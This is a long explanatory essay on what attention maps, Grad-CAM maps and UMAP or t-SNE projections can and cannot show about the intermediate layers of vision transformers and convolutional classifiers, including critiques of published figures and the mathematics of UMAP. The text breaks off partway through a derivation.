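# What attention maps and UMAP plots can show about the intermediate layers of image classifiers

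## Blocks, features, attention maps and projections

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "speedboat". Most current classifiers are neural networks. They pass the picture through a stack of similar units called blocks, and each block works on the numbers from the previous one. A feature is the vector of numbers that a block outputs for the whole image or for one patch of it.

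The blocks between the input image and the final scores make up the intermediate layers. Their outputs are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers turn them into pictures. Two common kinds are the attention map, a heat map laid over the image, and the projection, a scatter plot with one dot per image, made with a method such as UMAP or t-SNE. Many researchers publish both for several depths and infer from them what kind of information each depth holds. Whether that inference is sound depends on which numbers went into the pictures and who chose them.

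### One image through a vision transformer

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies an architecture built for text to images with as few changes as possible. For example, ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, has 12 blocks and can take as input a photograph of a cat that is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

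The network first cuts the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of 768 new numbers, called the patch's token (the two counts match by coincidence at this model size). The network then adds a learned position vector to every token, because otherwise the blocks could not distinguish a patch at the top left from an identical patch at the bottom right. It also puts one extra token in front, the class token, whose starting value is a learned vector that is the same for every image. So 197 tokens enter and leave each block, from block 1 through block 12. A small classifier then computes the class scores from only the class token's final 768 numbers.

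Each block has two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. The feed-forward step treats each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinking them back. With z for the tokens that enter the block, and LN for a normalisation that rescales each token's numbers, the whole block is two lines:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

output = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

The "z +" and "z′ +" are residual connections: each step computes a correction and adds it to its input. A token at the output of block 6 therefore equals its starting value plus twelve corrections, six from attention and six from feed-forward steps. Because a block's feature is this running total, a picture of "block 6" depicts the starting value and the corrections from all six blocks combined.

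How much of the total is carried over and how much is new varies with the token. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the size of the carried-over part with the size of the correction. In the first half of the network, the class token mostly passed through unchanged while the patch tokens received large corrections. In the second half, this reversed. The class token starts out identical for every image, so if the first few blocks barely change it, the class tokens for a cat and a speedboat must still lie close together in a plot at that depth, however much the patch tokens differ by then.

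Each block of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 outputs a stack of grids rather than tokens. There is one grid per channel, and each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at every position. The filters are small, so each number in an early block depends on only a small part of the image. Later stages have coarser grids and more channels, and the last stage of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the averages to a linear classifier.

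A ViT's early blocks are not limited in this way. Any token can draw on any other from block 1 onwards, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that parts of the lowest blocks attend to most of the image. Whether a ViT's shallow layers are local therefore has to be tested, whereas a ResNet's are local by design.

### What "the feature of block 6" can mean

A caption that reads "features of block 6" leaves a choice open. For ViT-Base and a 224-pixel image, these are the main options:

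| What one dot in the plot stands for | Numbers per dot | Dots per image |
|---|---|---|
| The class token | 768 | 1 |
| The mean of the patch tokens | 768 | 1 |
| Class token joined to the mean of the patch tokens | 1,536 | 1 |
| All 197 tokens, flattened into one vector | 151,296 | 1 |
| A single patch token | 768 | 196 |
| The class token midway through the feed-forward step | 3,072 | 1 |

Papers differ in which token features they use. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) studied a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. They plotted class tokens, mean patch tokens and single patch tokens separately for all 12 blocks, and saw the same trend in each. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins the class token to the mean of the patch tokens. One of its models, SigLIP 2, has no class token, so the paper uses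 the output of a separate pooling module instead. *Cluster Paths* (2025) describes its features from blocks 0, 4 and 8 of a ViT as the "mean-pooled CLS token", where CLS means class. Each image has only one class token to average, so the reader can't tell which features the paper used.

The choice among these options matters because they behave differently. Raghu and colleagues tested several of them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on each block's frozen features, using ten labelled images per class. In a ViT trained to classify from the class token, the average over all tokens did as well as the class token until the last several blocks, where it levelled off. Single patch tokens did very poorly. In a related model trained to classify from the average of its tokens, a single token from the top block did about as well as all of them pooled. So whether a deep patch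 token reveals the class can depend on which tokens the model was trained to classify from, and plots don't show this.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports a result that is in tension with this. A ViT's trained classification head, applied to single patch tokens without further training, classified 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average, and 80.16% with the best patch. Using a trained head instead of a probe fitted to ten examples per class may account for part of the gap. Either way, a finding about patch tokens in one trained ViT is a poor guide to another.

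Researchers also have to choose where inside the block to take the numbers. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) lists eight places: after each of the two normalisations, after the attention step, after the first addition, at the wide middle of the feed-forward step before and after its nonlinear function, at the end of that step, and after the second addition. The last of these is the block's output and the usual choice. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues trained probes at all eight places in every block of an 86-million-parameter ViT and reported the best block for each place. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, probes reached 92.07% accuracy at the block output and 85.30% just after the nonlinear function. On a version of the same photographs with speckle noise, the block output did worse than the point after the nonlinear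 function, with 59.80% against 63.35%.

Distances between tokens also change within a block. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens at successive points in DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. The normalisation before the attention step reduced the similarity to about zero, and the attention step raised it again markedly. Plots made before and after a single operation in the same block could therefore differ in how far they place the class tokens from the patch tokens.

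Convolutional networks require further choices because their grids change size with depth. Raghu and colleagues cut the ResNet grids into small squares and flattened them, so that early blocks with few channels would not be at a disadvantage, and then pooled every grid to the size of the last one. The flattening made very little difference. Comparisons across architectures are looser still. *HOLE* (2025) studies layers 9 and 11 of a ViT and, for ResNet-50, the output of the fourth and last group of blocks. All of these come late in their networks, but "layer" refers to tokens in the ViT and to a stack of grids in ResNet-50.

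### Attention maps

The attention step works by weighted averages. From each token the block computes three shorter vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the values with those weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for text, gives the formula for all tokens at once. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the weights are

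A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of a query, and the output is A times the matrix of values. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large inputs push the softmax into a region where training stalls, hence the division by √d. The softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides by the row's sum. If a row had only three entries, 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

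The weights in a row always sum to one, so they show only how attention is divided among the patches. Some patch will have the largest weight even if none was relevant.

Each block of ViT-Base runs twelve such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and with d = 64. Each head produces a 197 by 197 matrix A, so one photograph yields 12 blocks × 12 heads = 144 matrices, with 28,368 rows in total. An attention map is one of those rows, or an average of several. The usual method takes the class token's row, drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the remaining 196 weights on the 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

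Drawing an attention map requires choosing a query token, a head (or an average of heads), a layer and a colour scale. Published maps differ in all four choices.

- *VAT* (2025), on a model that outputs actions, averages over all heads and over several "action tokens" that serve as queries, and draws higher values in lighter colours.
- *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) uses a single image patch as the query and marks it with a red cross. Its authors show only the third layer, because they found the clearest maps there.
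- The maps in the original ViT paper belong to no single layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the heads and multiplied the matrices of all layers together, a procedure with the name attention rollout.

Choosing a layer for its clear maps is fine for an illustration, but the figure then can't serve as evidence of how maps change with depth. The colour scale can also mislead. If a row is nearly uniform, every weight is close to 1/197, about 0.005. Software that stretches each map to the full range of colours will make the tiny differences between these weights look as strong as a real peak in another block.

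The map also leaves out most of the computation. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, a quantity becomes prominent in a head's output only if it is large in the values of the patches that receive high weight. A patch with a large weight and a value near zero looks bright on the map but contributes almost nothing to the output. The map also doesn't show the later steps, in which the block mixes the twelve heads, adds the result to the running total and applies the feed-forward step. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews the dispute, mostly over language models, about whether attention weights explain a model's output.

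### Activation maps

Papers on convolutional networks show heat maps that look much like attention maps, and sometimes call them that. They are activation maps, computed with different formulas, because a plain convolutional network has no queries, keys or attention softmax.

The simplest kind of map combines all the channels into one grid. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) took the stack of grids from a block and, at every position, summed the absolute values of all channels, or their squares or higher powers. Channel values of 3, 0 and 0 give the same sum of absolute values as 1, 1 and 1, but their squares sum to 9 instead of 3. The paper states the assumption behind all such maps, that the size of an activation indicates how important it is for that input. The map does not provide a test of this assumption, and its formula does not include a class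 or the output.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does refer to the output. Pick a class, say "cat", and a convolutional layer with channel grids A₁, A₂ and so on. For each channel, compute how much the cat score would change with a small change at each position, and average this over all positions to get one weight αₖ. The map is then

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only positions which favour "cat" remain. Ask for "dog" instead and the same photograph gives a different map. The weights αₖ depend on every layer between the chosen one and the output, which means that a Grad-CAM map of an early layer describes the early layer together with the rest of the network.

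Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps discriminate between classes much less well in shallower layers of a ResNet. This may be partly due to the method rather than the layers themselves. The method gives each channel a single weight for the whole picture, which is a crude summary of a channel that responds to edges everywhere.

### Projections

A projection is a plot with one dot per image, coloured by class. A researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand images through the network and takes the same feature from each (the class token after block 6, for instance), which gives a table with one row per image and 768 columns. A projection method then assigns every row two coordinates. PCA does this with a fixed linear formula, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep images that are neighbours in the table near each other on the page. The standard versions of all three methods place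 the dots without using the class labels, and the researcher adds the colours afterwards. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) has a typical UMAP plot, which shows the penultimate layer of a classifier of candidate detections in astronomy. The colours mark correct and mistaken decisions, and the paper includes a warning not to over-interpret long distances. To compare layers at different depths, authors repeat the plot for each one. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) has a separate t-SNE plot for each of the 24 layers of a model for tissue images.

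### The usual argument

Put the two kinds of picture side by side for several depths, and an argument suggests itself. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Attention or activation maps from shallow blocks look different from maps of deep blocks.
2. In the projections, the classes overlap at shallow blocks and form separate groups at deep ones.
3. A change in the pictures reflects a change in the information that the features carry.
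4. So shallow blocks carry local, low-level information, and deep blocks carry information about the class.

*When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) is a clear example. It shows the class token's attention maps and PCA pictures of the features from several layers of a vision encoder. It finds textures and edges in the shallow layers and abstract meaning in the deep ones, and calls the two sets of pictures "strong, complementary evidence" for distinct stages of processing. Papers often leave step 3 unstated, but *LUNCH* (2025), which describes a classifier for bursts of high-energy radiation, states it for projections, saying that clearly separate clusters in the UMAP plot would indicate that the features encode what is distinctive about each class.

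The first premise is shaky because descriptions of the attention maps disagree. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* reports that attention is broad and scattered in the shallow layers, narrows to local regions in the middle layers and disperses again at the end. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) reports that attention is concentrated on specific regions in the lower layers and scattered in the higher ones. The networks and query tokens differ, so both accounts may well be accurate. But both papers conclude that low layers handle textures and edges while high layers handle concepts. If scattered and concentrated shallow maps support that conclusion equally well, the shape of the maps is little evidence for it.

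Step 3 has a deeper problem because information about the class, in the strict sense of what an ideal observer could work out from all the tokens, cannot increase with depth. Each block computes its output only from the output of the block before it, so anything the observer could work out about the class from the tokens after block 12 could also be worked out from the tokens after block 6, or from the pixels. The class token can gain information, since it draws on the other tokens. Information about the class does become easier to extract with depth, but the usual argument does not distinguish ease of extraction from the amount of information.

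### Present, arranged, used

"The layer carries class information" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

It can mean that the information is present. Class information is present in a block of a classifier if someone can build a reader that recovers the class of new images from that block's features. The information may not be visible on inspection, just as a household's yearly grocery spending can be calculated from a box of receipts but not seen by looking into the box. The claim has to specify the reader, because a more powerful one will recover more. The usual standard is a linear probe.

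Features can be arranged by class, meaning that images of one class lie closer to each other than to images of other classes in the full 768 dimensions, before any projection. Features can also contain class information without being arranged this way. Suppose that cats and dogs differ reliably along one direction in the feature space, while brightness and pose vary far more along many others. A linear probe that finds the one direction will separate the two classes almost perfectly, but a cat's nearest neighbours will include both cats and dogs in similar light, so a plot that preserves neighbours will show the classes mixed.

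It can also mean that the network uses the information. Information can be easy to read without being used. A car's dashboard displays the outside temperature, for example, but the driver takes the same road to work whether it reads 5 degrees or 15. Looking at the display doesn't show whether the route depends on it; one has to change the reading and see whether the route changes. For a classifier, that means altering or removing the information in a block and checking whether the class scores change.

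A projection mainly shows how features are arranged, and only indirectly, because the method reduces 768 dimensions to two. Concluding that block 3 lacks class information because the colours overlap in its plot turns evidence about arrangement into a claim about what information is present. Attention maps are closer to showing what the network uses, since the attention weights are part of the computation. However, claiming that block 10 recognises the cat by its face, because the face is bright in a heat map, is a claim about what would happen to the "cat" score if the face were removed, and drawing the map doesn't test that.

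## What published figures show and what their authors conclude

Published attention maps and projections are observational evidence. Researchers ran a trained network on some images, recorded its features or attention weights, and plotted them, without changing anything inside the network to test the effect. How well a figure supports a conclusion depends on what the researchers plotted, for which model and images, and how far the conclusion goes beyond what they observed.

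### Early layer-by-layer projections

Researchers were plotting intermediate features before vision transformers existed. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) made t-SNE plots of features from two layers of a convolutional network, the first pooling layer and a layer close to the output. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the plots used images held out from training. The dots, coloured by broad category, formed groups in the plot of the later layer but not in the plot of the first pooling layer. *DeCAF* describes this as compatible with the common view that early layers learn low-level features and later ones learn semantic features.

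Mixed class colours in a UMAP plot of an early layer are compatible with the layer lacking class information, but they don't establish it. An early convolutional feature records where each edge lies in the picture, so shifting a photograph of a dog by 50 pixels changes its first-layer feature a great deal. Its nearest neighbours therefore tend to be pictures with similar edges in similar places, whatever they depict. This alone can mix the colours, even if the class information is present.

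In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) applied t-SNE to the hidden layers of networks trained on three standard image datasets. They also projected features from before training. This is a useful control because images of the same handwritten digit have similar pixels, so even a network with random weights can group them by class to some extent. Without the "before" plot, a reader can't tell how much of the grouping in a deep layer is due to training.

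Recent papers use the same design with more panels. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, plotted 12 blocks. More panels make a trend easier to see, but each panel comes from a separate run of the projection method. A group can therefore appear on the left for block 4 and on the right for block 8 without having moved in the feature space.

### Attention distance

Attention maps show one query at a time, so comparing whole layers by eye is slow. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarised them with a number called attention distance, the average distance across the image between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention weights. For one head, with N patches, it is

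D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · d(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j and d(pᵢ, pⱼ) is the distance between their positions. Suppose that a patch gives half its weight to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away. Its average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 160 = 36.8 pixels, and 32 of those come from the one distant patch.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed attention distance, or how far from the query patch a head attends, over 128 images for each of the 16 heads in every layer. In the lower layers the heads differed widely, with some attending to much of the image and others staying at or near the query patch. The distance grew with depth for all heads, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. The early layers therefore contain both local and global heads, although people often cite this result as showing that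 shallow layers are local. An attention map that averages all the heads of an early layer mixes the two kinds and doesn't accurately show either.

The same paper also compares the plain transformer with hybrid models that put a ResNet in front of it, which is more informative than the curve alone. The strongly local heads were less pronounced in the hybrids. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that these heads may serve a similar function to early convolutional layers, which would explain why they are less pronounced in a network that already has convolutions.

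A large attention distance is harder to interpret than a small one. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image has an attention distance of about 117 pixels, because two random points in a square are on average 0.52 side lengths apart. If every patch instead puts all its weight on one shared patch, the distance is about 86 pixels when that patch is in the centre and 171 when it is in a corner. So a high value in a deep layer might mean that the layer combines information from the whole object, that the head weights all patches equally, or that every patch attends to the same spot in the background.

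Attention distance also doesn't always rise with depth in vision transformers, so it is wrong to say in general that their shallow layers attend locally. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* used 1,000 images to measure the distance in CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match images with their captions. The distance started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again at the end. Two other encoders, InternViT and SigLIP, had the same U shape. Averaging over heads can't explain the difference from the original ViT, where the distance rose for every head. Differences in training may explain it, since the original ViT learned from class labels.

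The paper presents the U shape as strong support for its account of distinct processing stages, the last of which integrates meaning. It first based that account on pictures of "information flow", which link each patch to the patch it attends to most. One of its two distance measures is the average length of those links. This measure shows that the pattern holds over 1,000 images and not just in the printed examples, but it isn't a second kind of evidence. It also doesn't measure meaning, and the U-shaped curve would look the same if the deep layers carried no information about the class.

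### Final-layer attention, read in two ways

The deepest layers are where the inference from pictures matters most, and two recent papers read very different pictures there in the same way.

Khanna, Irgau and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLoRA*, adapt vision transformers trained on everyday photographs to satellite images. Their method continues the original training on the new images, but fully retrains only one or two blocks and makes small corrections to the rest. They use attention maps to help justify their choice of which blocks to retrain. Their figure covers three satellite images and seven models, with maps from the beginning, middle and end of a 24-block network. The table puts their description of the models based on DINOv2 next to the account of CLIP.

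| Blocks | Khanna and colleagues: DINOv2 models, satellite images | *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*: CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sparse, with spikes on seemingly random patches; perhaps a form of caching for later blocks | Broad and scattered; a first screening that captures textures and edges |
| Middle | Diffuse, around the central object and along the border; local properties such as texture | Gathered on edges and local regions; extraction of local structure |
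| Last | Gathered on the central object; global semantic information | Spread out again, with the focus on a few "summary tokens"; global semantic information |

Both papers conclude that the last blocks are semantic. Khanna and colleagues base this on attention gathering on the object. The CLIP paper bases it on attention spreading out again and settling on a few patches whose features, according to the paper, no longer describe their own part of the image. Because the two papers draw the same conclusion from different patterns, it is unclear what final-layer map would count against it.

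Khanna and colleagues also drew maps for MAE, a ViT trained only to reconstruct hidden patches. Its final blocks put more weight on the border of the satellite images. After continued training on such images, the attention moved to the central object, and they take this as a sign that the model had adapted. Linear probes on the patch features also recovered the image class less well from MAE than from DINOv2. So within this set of models, a border-heavy map was indeed evidence against a model, since attention to the object went together with class information that was easier to recover.

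By the same standard, however, CLIP's scattered final maps would be a sign of weak semantics, and *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* concludes the opposite. The models were trained differently and the papers use different kinds of images, so each paper may be right about its own network. If so, neither pattern is a general sign of semantic processing, and a researcher with a new network can't tell from its final-layer map which interpretation applies.

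Some of the contrast may also come from how the maps were prepared. Khanna and colleagues cut off attention scores more than five standard deviations from the mean before plotting, because ViTs of this type sometimes put unusually high weight on background patches. Without this cutoff, if one background patch had a weight of 0.30 and the patches on the object had 0.01 each, a linear colour scale would draw the object at about 3% of full brightness and the map would look almost black. But in the account of CLIP, a few patches with very high weight are the mark of semantic integration, whereas Khanna and colleagues classed such patches as artifacts and removed them. The two figures alone can't show whether the patches play the same role in both networks, but the maps might have looked more alike with the same treatment of outliers.

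All three images in the satellite figure have the object in the middle, so a block that gave most weight to the centre of the frame, whatever was there, would produce the same maps. Images with the object near a corner would show whether the weight follows the object or stays at the centre.

Khanna and colleagues did not rely on the maps alone. Their probes for the position of a patch were most accurate in the middle blocks, and their probes for the image class improved in the deeper ones. This is better evidence about what the features contain, and it places the peak of positional information in the middle of the network instead of at the start. They also tested the practical decision. After retraining, they classified satellite images into 62 categories with a linear probe on the features of the last four blocks:

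| Block fully retrained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original DINOv2) | 69.00 |
| First | 75.97 |
| Ninth | 75.45 |
| Second to last | 77.40 |
| Last | 77.48 |

Retraining the last block worked best of the four, about two percentage points better than retraining the ninth. This supports the decision but is weak evidence about the attention maps, because a late block might be the best one to retrain for other reasons. One is that the probe reads its features from the last four blocks.

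*When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* also uses its maps to compress images so that a language model with a vision encoder can still answer questions about them. Its program averages the class token's attention over CLIP's first three layers and allocates more bits to the patches with high weights, which the paper calls "semantically critical regions". Maps from deeper layers worked less well. Given the paper's account that shallow layers extract textures and edges while deep ones handle meaning, one might have expected the deep maps to be better at finding the meaningful regions.

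The two claims can be reconciled because where a layer attends is different from what its features contain. Objects usually have more edges and contrast than their background, so a map of edges can also show where the objects are. An attention map from a deep layer that puts most of its weight on a few summary tokens would be a poor guide to location, even if the layer's features were rich in semantic information.

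### Choosing which maps to print

Any figure of attention maps shows only a small selection. ViT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 24 × 16 × 196 = 75,264 patch-to-image maps for one 224-pixel photograph, before any averaging. A figure has room for perhaps twenty. If only one map in a thousand happened to outline an object neatly, there would be about 75 to choose from.

*Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* compares third-layer attention maps from CLIP, DINOv2 and the paper's own model, a ViT-Large trained together with a language model to answer questions about images. The authors chose the third layer because its maps were clear. Some other layers produced diffuse attention, which they describe as a known artifact. They used the same layer for every model, which is fairer than picking the best layer for each.

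This paper, like the two before it, finds meaning in attention maps, but in a layer near the input. When the query patch lies on an elephant, a sheep or a giraffe, the model attends to distant parts of the image that are semantically related. The authors conclude that their training gives the network a high-level semantic understanding, so that it groups image regions by conceptual meaning and not just by low-level features. This is surprising because the third layer of a 24-layer network is usually thought to represent textures and edges.

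Texture matching could be a simpler explanation for the animal pictures. Elephants in the same photograph have the same colour and wrinkled skin, so a layer that matched patches by texture alone would also link them. A photograph of an elephant beside a grey, wrinkled rock would be a better test. The figure also includes pictures of abstract concepts, which are harder to explain by texture, but those are chosen examples too. The paper also reports how well the network performs at image segmentation with its weights frozen. These results are good evidence that the network's features are useful, but they measure the network as a whole and don't show what its third layer does.

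Showing a random sample of attention maps is an easy way to avoid cherry-picking. Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed a few maps labelled as representative and, in an appendix, a larger set labelled as a random selection. Readers can use the random set to judge how often the maps highlight the object. These maps combine the attention of all layers, so they don't show what any individual layer attends to, but random sampling would work just as well for maps of a single layer and head.

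Projections involve a similar choice, since the dots need not be images. In a small ViT with 384 numbers per token, one can take the number at the same position in every patch token and arrange these values on the patch grid. Doing this for every position gives 384 grids for one photograph, one per channel, and t-SNE can then plot each channel as a dot. A wide spread means that the channels respond to the photograph in different ways. Channels filled with random noise would also differ from one another, so the spread doesn't show that the channels hold rich information. The plot looks much like one with a dot per image, so a reader may mistake groups of channels for groups of images.

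### A UMAP plot offered as exploration

Niu, Song and Shen (2026), in *Sex Estimation from Footwear Outsole Impressions Using CNN Transfer Learning*, are more careful than most about what they conclude from their projections. They trained four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG16, to estimate the wearer's recorded sex from a scan of a shoe's sole. The dataset has 1,500 scans, five of each shoe from 150 used pairs. They applied UMAP to each network's penultimate layer.

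Niu and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the features to five dimensions but, unusually, plotted only the first two. Running UMAP with two dimensions fits the whole arrangement into the plot. These plots leave out three of the five coordinates, and UMAP, unlike PCA, does not rank its coordinates by importance. Two groups that overlap in the plot could be well apart in the third coordinate.

Niu and colleagues then correlated all five coordinates of the projection with nine properties of the scans that people can understand, among them contrast, footprint length, shoe brand and shoe size. They report associations with contrast, a measure of the frequencies in the image and summaries of its texture. They call the analysis exploratory and state that it is not meant as a causal explanation of the networks' decisions.

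The caution is justified. Five coordinates and nine descriptors give 45 correlations for each network and 180 for all four, so some would probably be sizeable by chance. The correlations also describe UMAP's output, not the network's features. Rotating a UMAP plot by 45 degrees keeps every distance the same but changes the correlation of contrast with the horizontal axis. Class separation scores computed on the plot have a related problem, since UMAP can itself alter the separation.

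The repeated scans also make tight groups in the plot harder to interpret. UMAP used 15 nearest neighbours. Each scan has four near-copies from the same shoe and up to five scans from the other shoe in the pair, so up to nine of its 15 neighbours could come from the same person's shoes. The tight groups might therefore be pairs of shoes. Both shoes in a pair have the same wearer, so these groups would have a single colour for sex even if the network had learned nothing about sex in general.

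The same issue affects the accuracy figures. Niu and colleagues put all the scans of a given shoe in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the most obvious leak, but the two shoes of a pair could still be separated. With 80% of the shoes in the training set, about four in five test shoes would be expected to have their partner there. The fully retrained ResNet-50 reached 99.33% accuracy on the test shoes and VGG16 reached 92.67%, and part of that accuracy may come from training on the other shoe of the pair.

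The accuracies are better evidence about the features than the plots are. Conventional classifiers that used 29 hand-defined descriptors, including brand and size, reached at most 70.00% on the same test shoes. This is the main support for the paper's claim that the networks capture information beyond those descriptors. Accuracy also depends on which version of a network supplies the features, and a plot labelled only "ResNet-50, penultimate layer" doesn't specify the version. When the researchers left the networks as they were after training on ImageNet and fitted a separate classifier to their features, VGG16 reached 87.00% and ResNet-50 reached 82.00%. After full retraining, ResNet-50 did better than VGG16.

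### The case for drawing them anyway

These figures are still worth making because they take little work. Running an image through the network once yields the features and attention weights of every block, and projecting a few thousand images adds little effort. Training a probe for each block requires labels and a decision about what to look for, and experiments that alter the network require even more. A plot is a sensible first step for someone who has just trained a model and wants to know whether anything has gone badly wrong.

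A projection also shows many images at once, so a researcher can see patterns that a single accuracy figure doesn't show, such as one class splitting into two groups or a few images lying far from all the others. In an interactive plot, the researcher can click on the odd dots to see the photographs they represent.

The best argument for the figures is that they can reveal something nobody was looking for. A probe tests only for the labels the researcher chose. A researcher who probes for sex in shoe scans will get an accuracy for sex. A plot in which the dots fall into hundreds of tiny clumps would lead the researcher to discover that each clump is one shoe, and that the test data needs a stricter split. Rauber and colleagues used plots to find interpretable clusters in the features of a network that classifies photographed house numbers, as well as groups of artificial neurons with apparently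 related roles.

Attention maps can show background patches with extreme weights that averages such as attention distance hide. A head with one dominant patch can have the same average as a head with evenly spread attention, but the dominant patch is obvious on a map. Khanna and colleagues were not looking for spikes when they noticed them on seemingly random patches in the first blocks of their DINOv2 models. They said only that the pattern "might suggest" caching. The spikes are a good reason to run an experiment, such as removing those patches and checking whether the later blocks still work.

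## What UMAP and t-SNE preserve, in mathematics

UMAP and t-SNE rescale the distances in the feature space separately for each image before placing any dots. The rescaling preserves which images are close to each other but discards most of the information about how close they are. The formulas therefore show which properties of a layer can appear in its plot.

### How UMAP turns distances into a graph

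McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology and category theory, but they also describe it computationally, as a method that builds a weighted graph and then draws it. The user chooses a number k, and the program finds the k nearest neighbours of every image in the feature space. It then ignores all other distances. With 5,000 images and k = 15, UMAP uses 15 of each image's 4,999 distances to other images.

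The program then converts these distances into weights between 0 and 1. If ρ is the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

UMAP sets σ separately for each image so that the k weights add up to log₂(k), a target McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment. The nearest neighbour has d = ρ, so its weight is always 1.

If k = 3 and an image's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, then ρ = 1 and the weights are 1, x and x², where x = exp(−1/σ). The weights must add up to log₂(3), about 1.585, so x + x² ≈ 0.585 and x ≈ 0.41. This gives σ ≈ 1.13 and weights of about 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

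An isolated image with neighbours at distances 100, 200 and 300 gets the same three weights as an image with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, because ρ and σ both grow by a factor of 100. McInnes and colleagues intend this, because their theory assumes that the data cover a curved surface evenly. UMAP makes the assumption hold by measuring distance in larger units where images are sparse. A group that is spread out in the feature space can therefore look as compact in the plot as a tight one.

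At this point each weight still applies in only one direction. A cat photograph may have a dog photograph among its 15 nearest neighbours while the dog photograph has 15 closer ones. UMAP combines the two weights a and b of each pair into a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities a and b occurs. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51, and weights of 0.41 and 0 combine to 0.41. Two images therefore have an edge between them in the graph if either is among the other's nearest neighbours.

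### How UMAP draws the graph

For two dots at distance d in the plot, UMAP defines a similarity of 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ). The constants a and b come from a setting for how tightly dots may pack. The similarity is 1 for dots that coincide and approaches 0 for dots far apart. The stated aim is to make these similarities match the weights in the graph. For a pair with weight μ in the graph and similarity ν in the plot, the published loss is, up to a constant,

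−μ log ν − (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)

This is smallest when ν = μ. Its first part pulls the two dots together and its second part pushes them apart.

Computing the push between every pair of dots would take too long, so the program samples pairs. It starts from a rough layout, normally one computed from the graph, and passes over the edges many times. In each pass, an edge of weight 0.41 has a 41% chance of being used. When an edge is used, the program moves its two dots closer together and pushes one of them away from a few random dots. The moves shrink to zero over the run.

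By the formula of McInnes and colleagues, the push is about 500 times weaker at a distance of ten units in the plot than at one unit. Two groups with no edges between them drift apart until the push is negligible or the steps run out. The edges would be absent whether the groups were 5 or 500 units apart in the feature space, so the graph doesn't encode the difference. The white space between the groups reflects the layout procedure and, to some extent, the starting positions.

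### The loss that UMAP minimises in practice

Sampling the pushes also changes what UMAP optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated its average effect. The pull has the intended strength, but the weight of the push is

(dᵢ + dⱼ)·m / 2n

instead of 1 − μ. Here n is the number of images, m is the number of random dots per pull, and dᵢ is the sum of the weights at image i, which is usually close to log₂(k). With 5,000 images, k = 15 and m = 5, this comes to about 0.004. Most pairs have no edge, and for them the published loss has a push of weight 1, about 250 times as much. (The formula holds exactly for a slightly altered program that also moves the random dots. Damrich and Hamprecht found that the alteration made no qualitative difference to the plots.)

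A short calculation shows what happens to the weights. For a single pair with pull μ and push r, the loss is lowest at

ν = μ / (μ + r)

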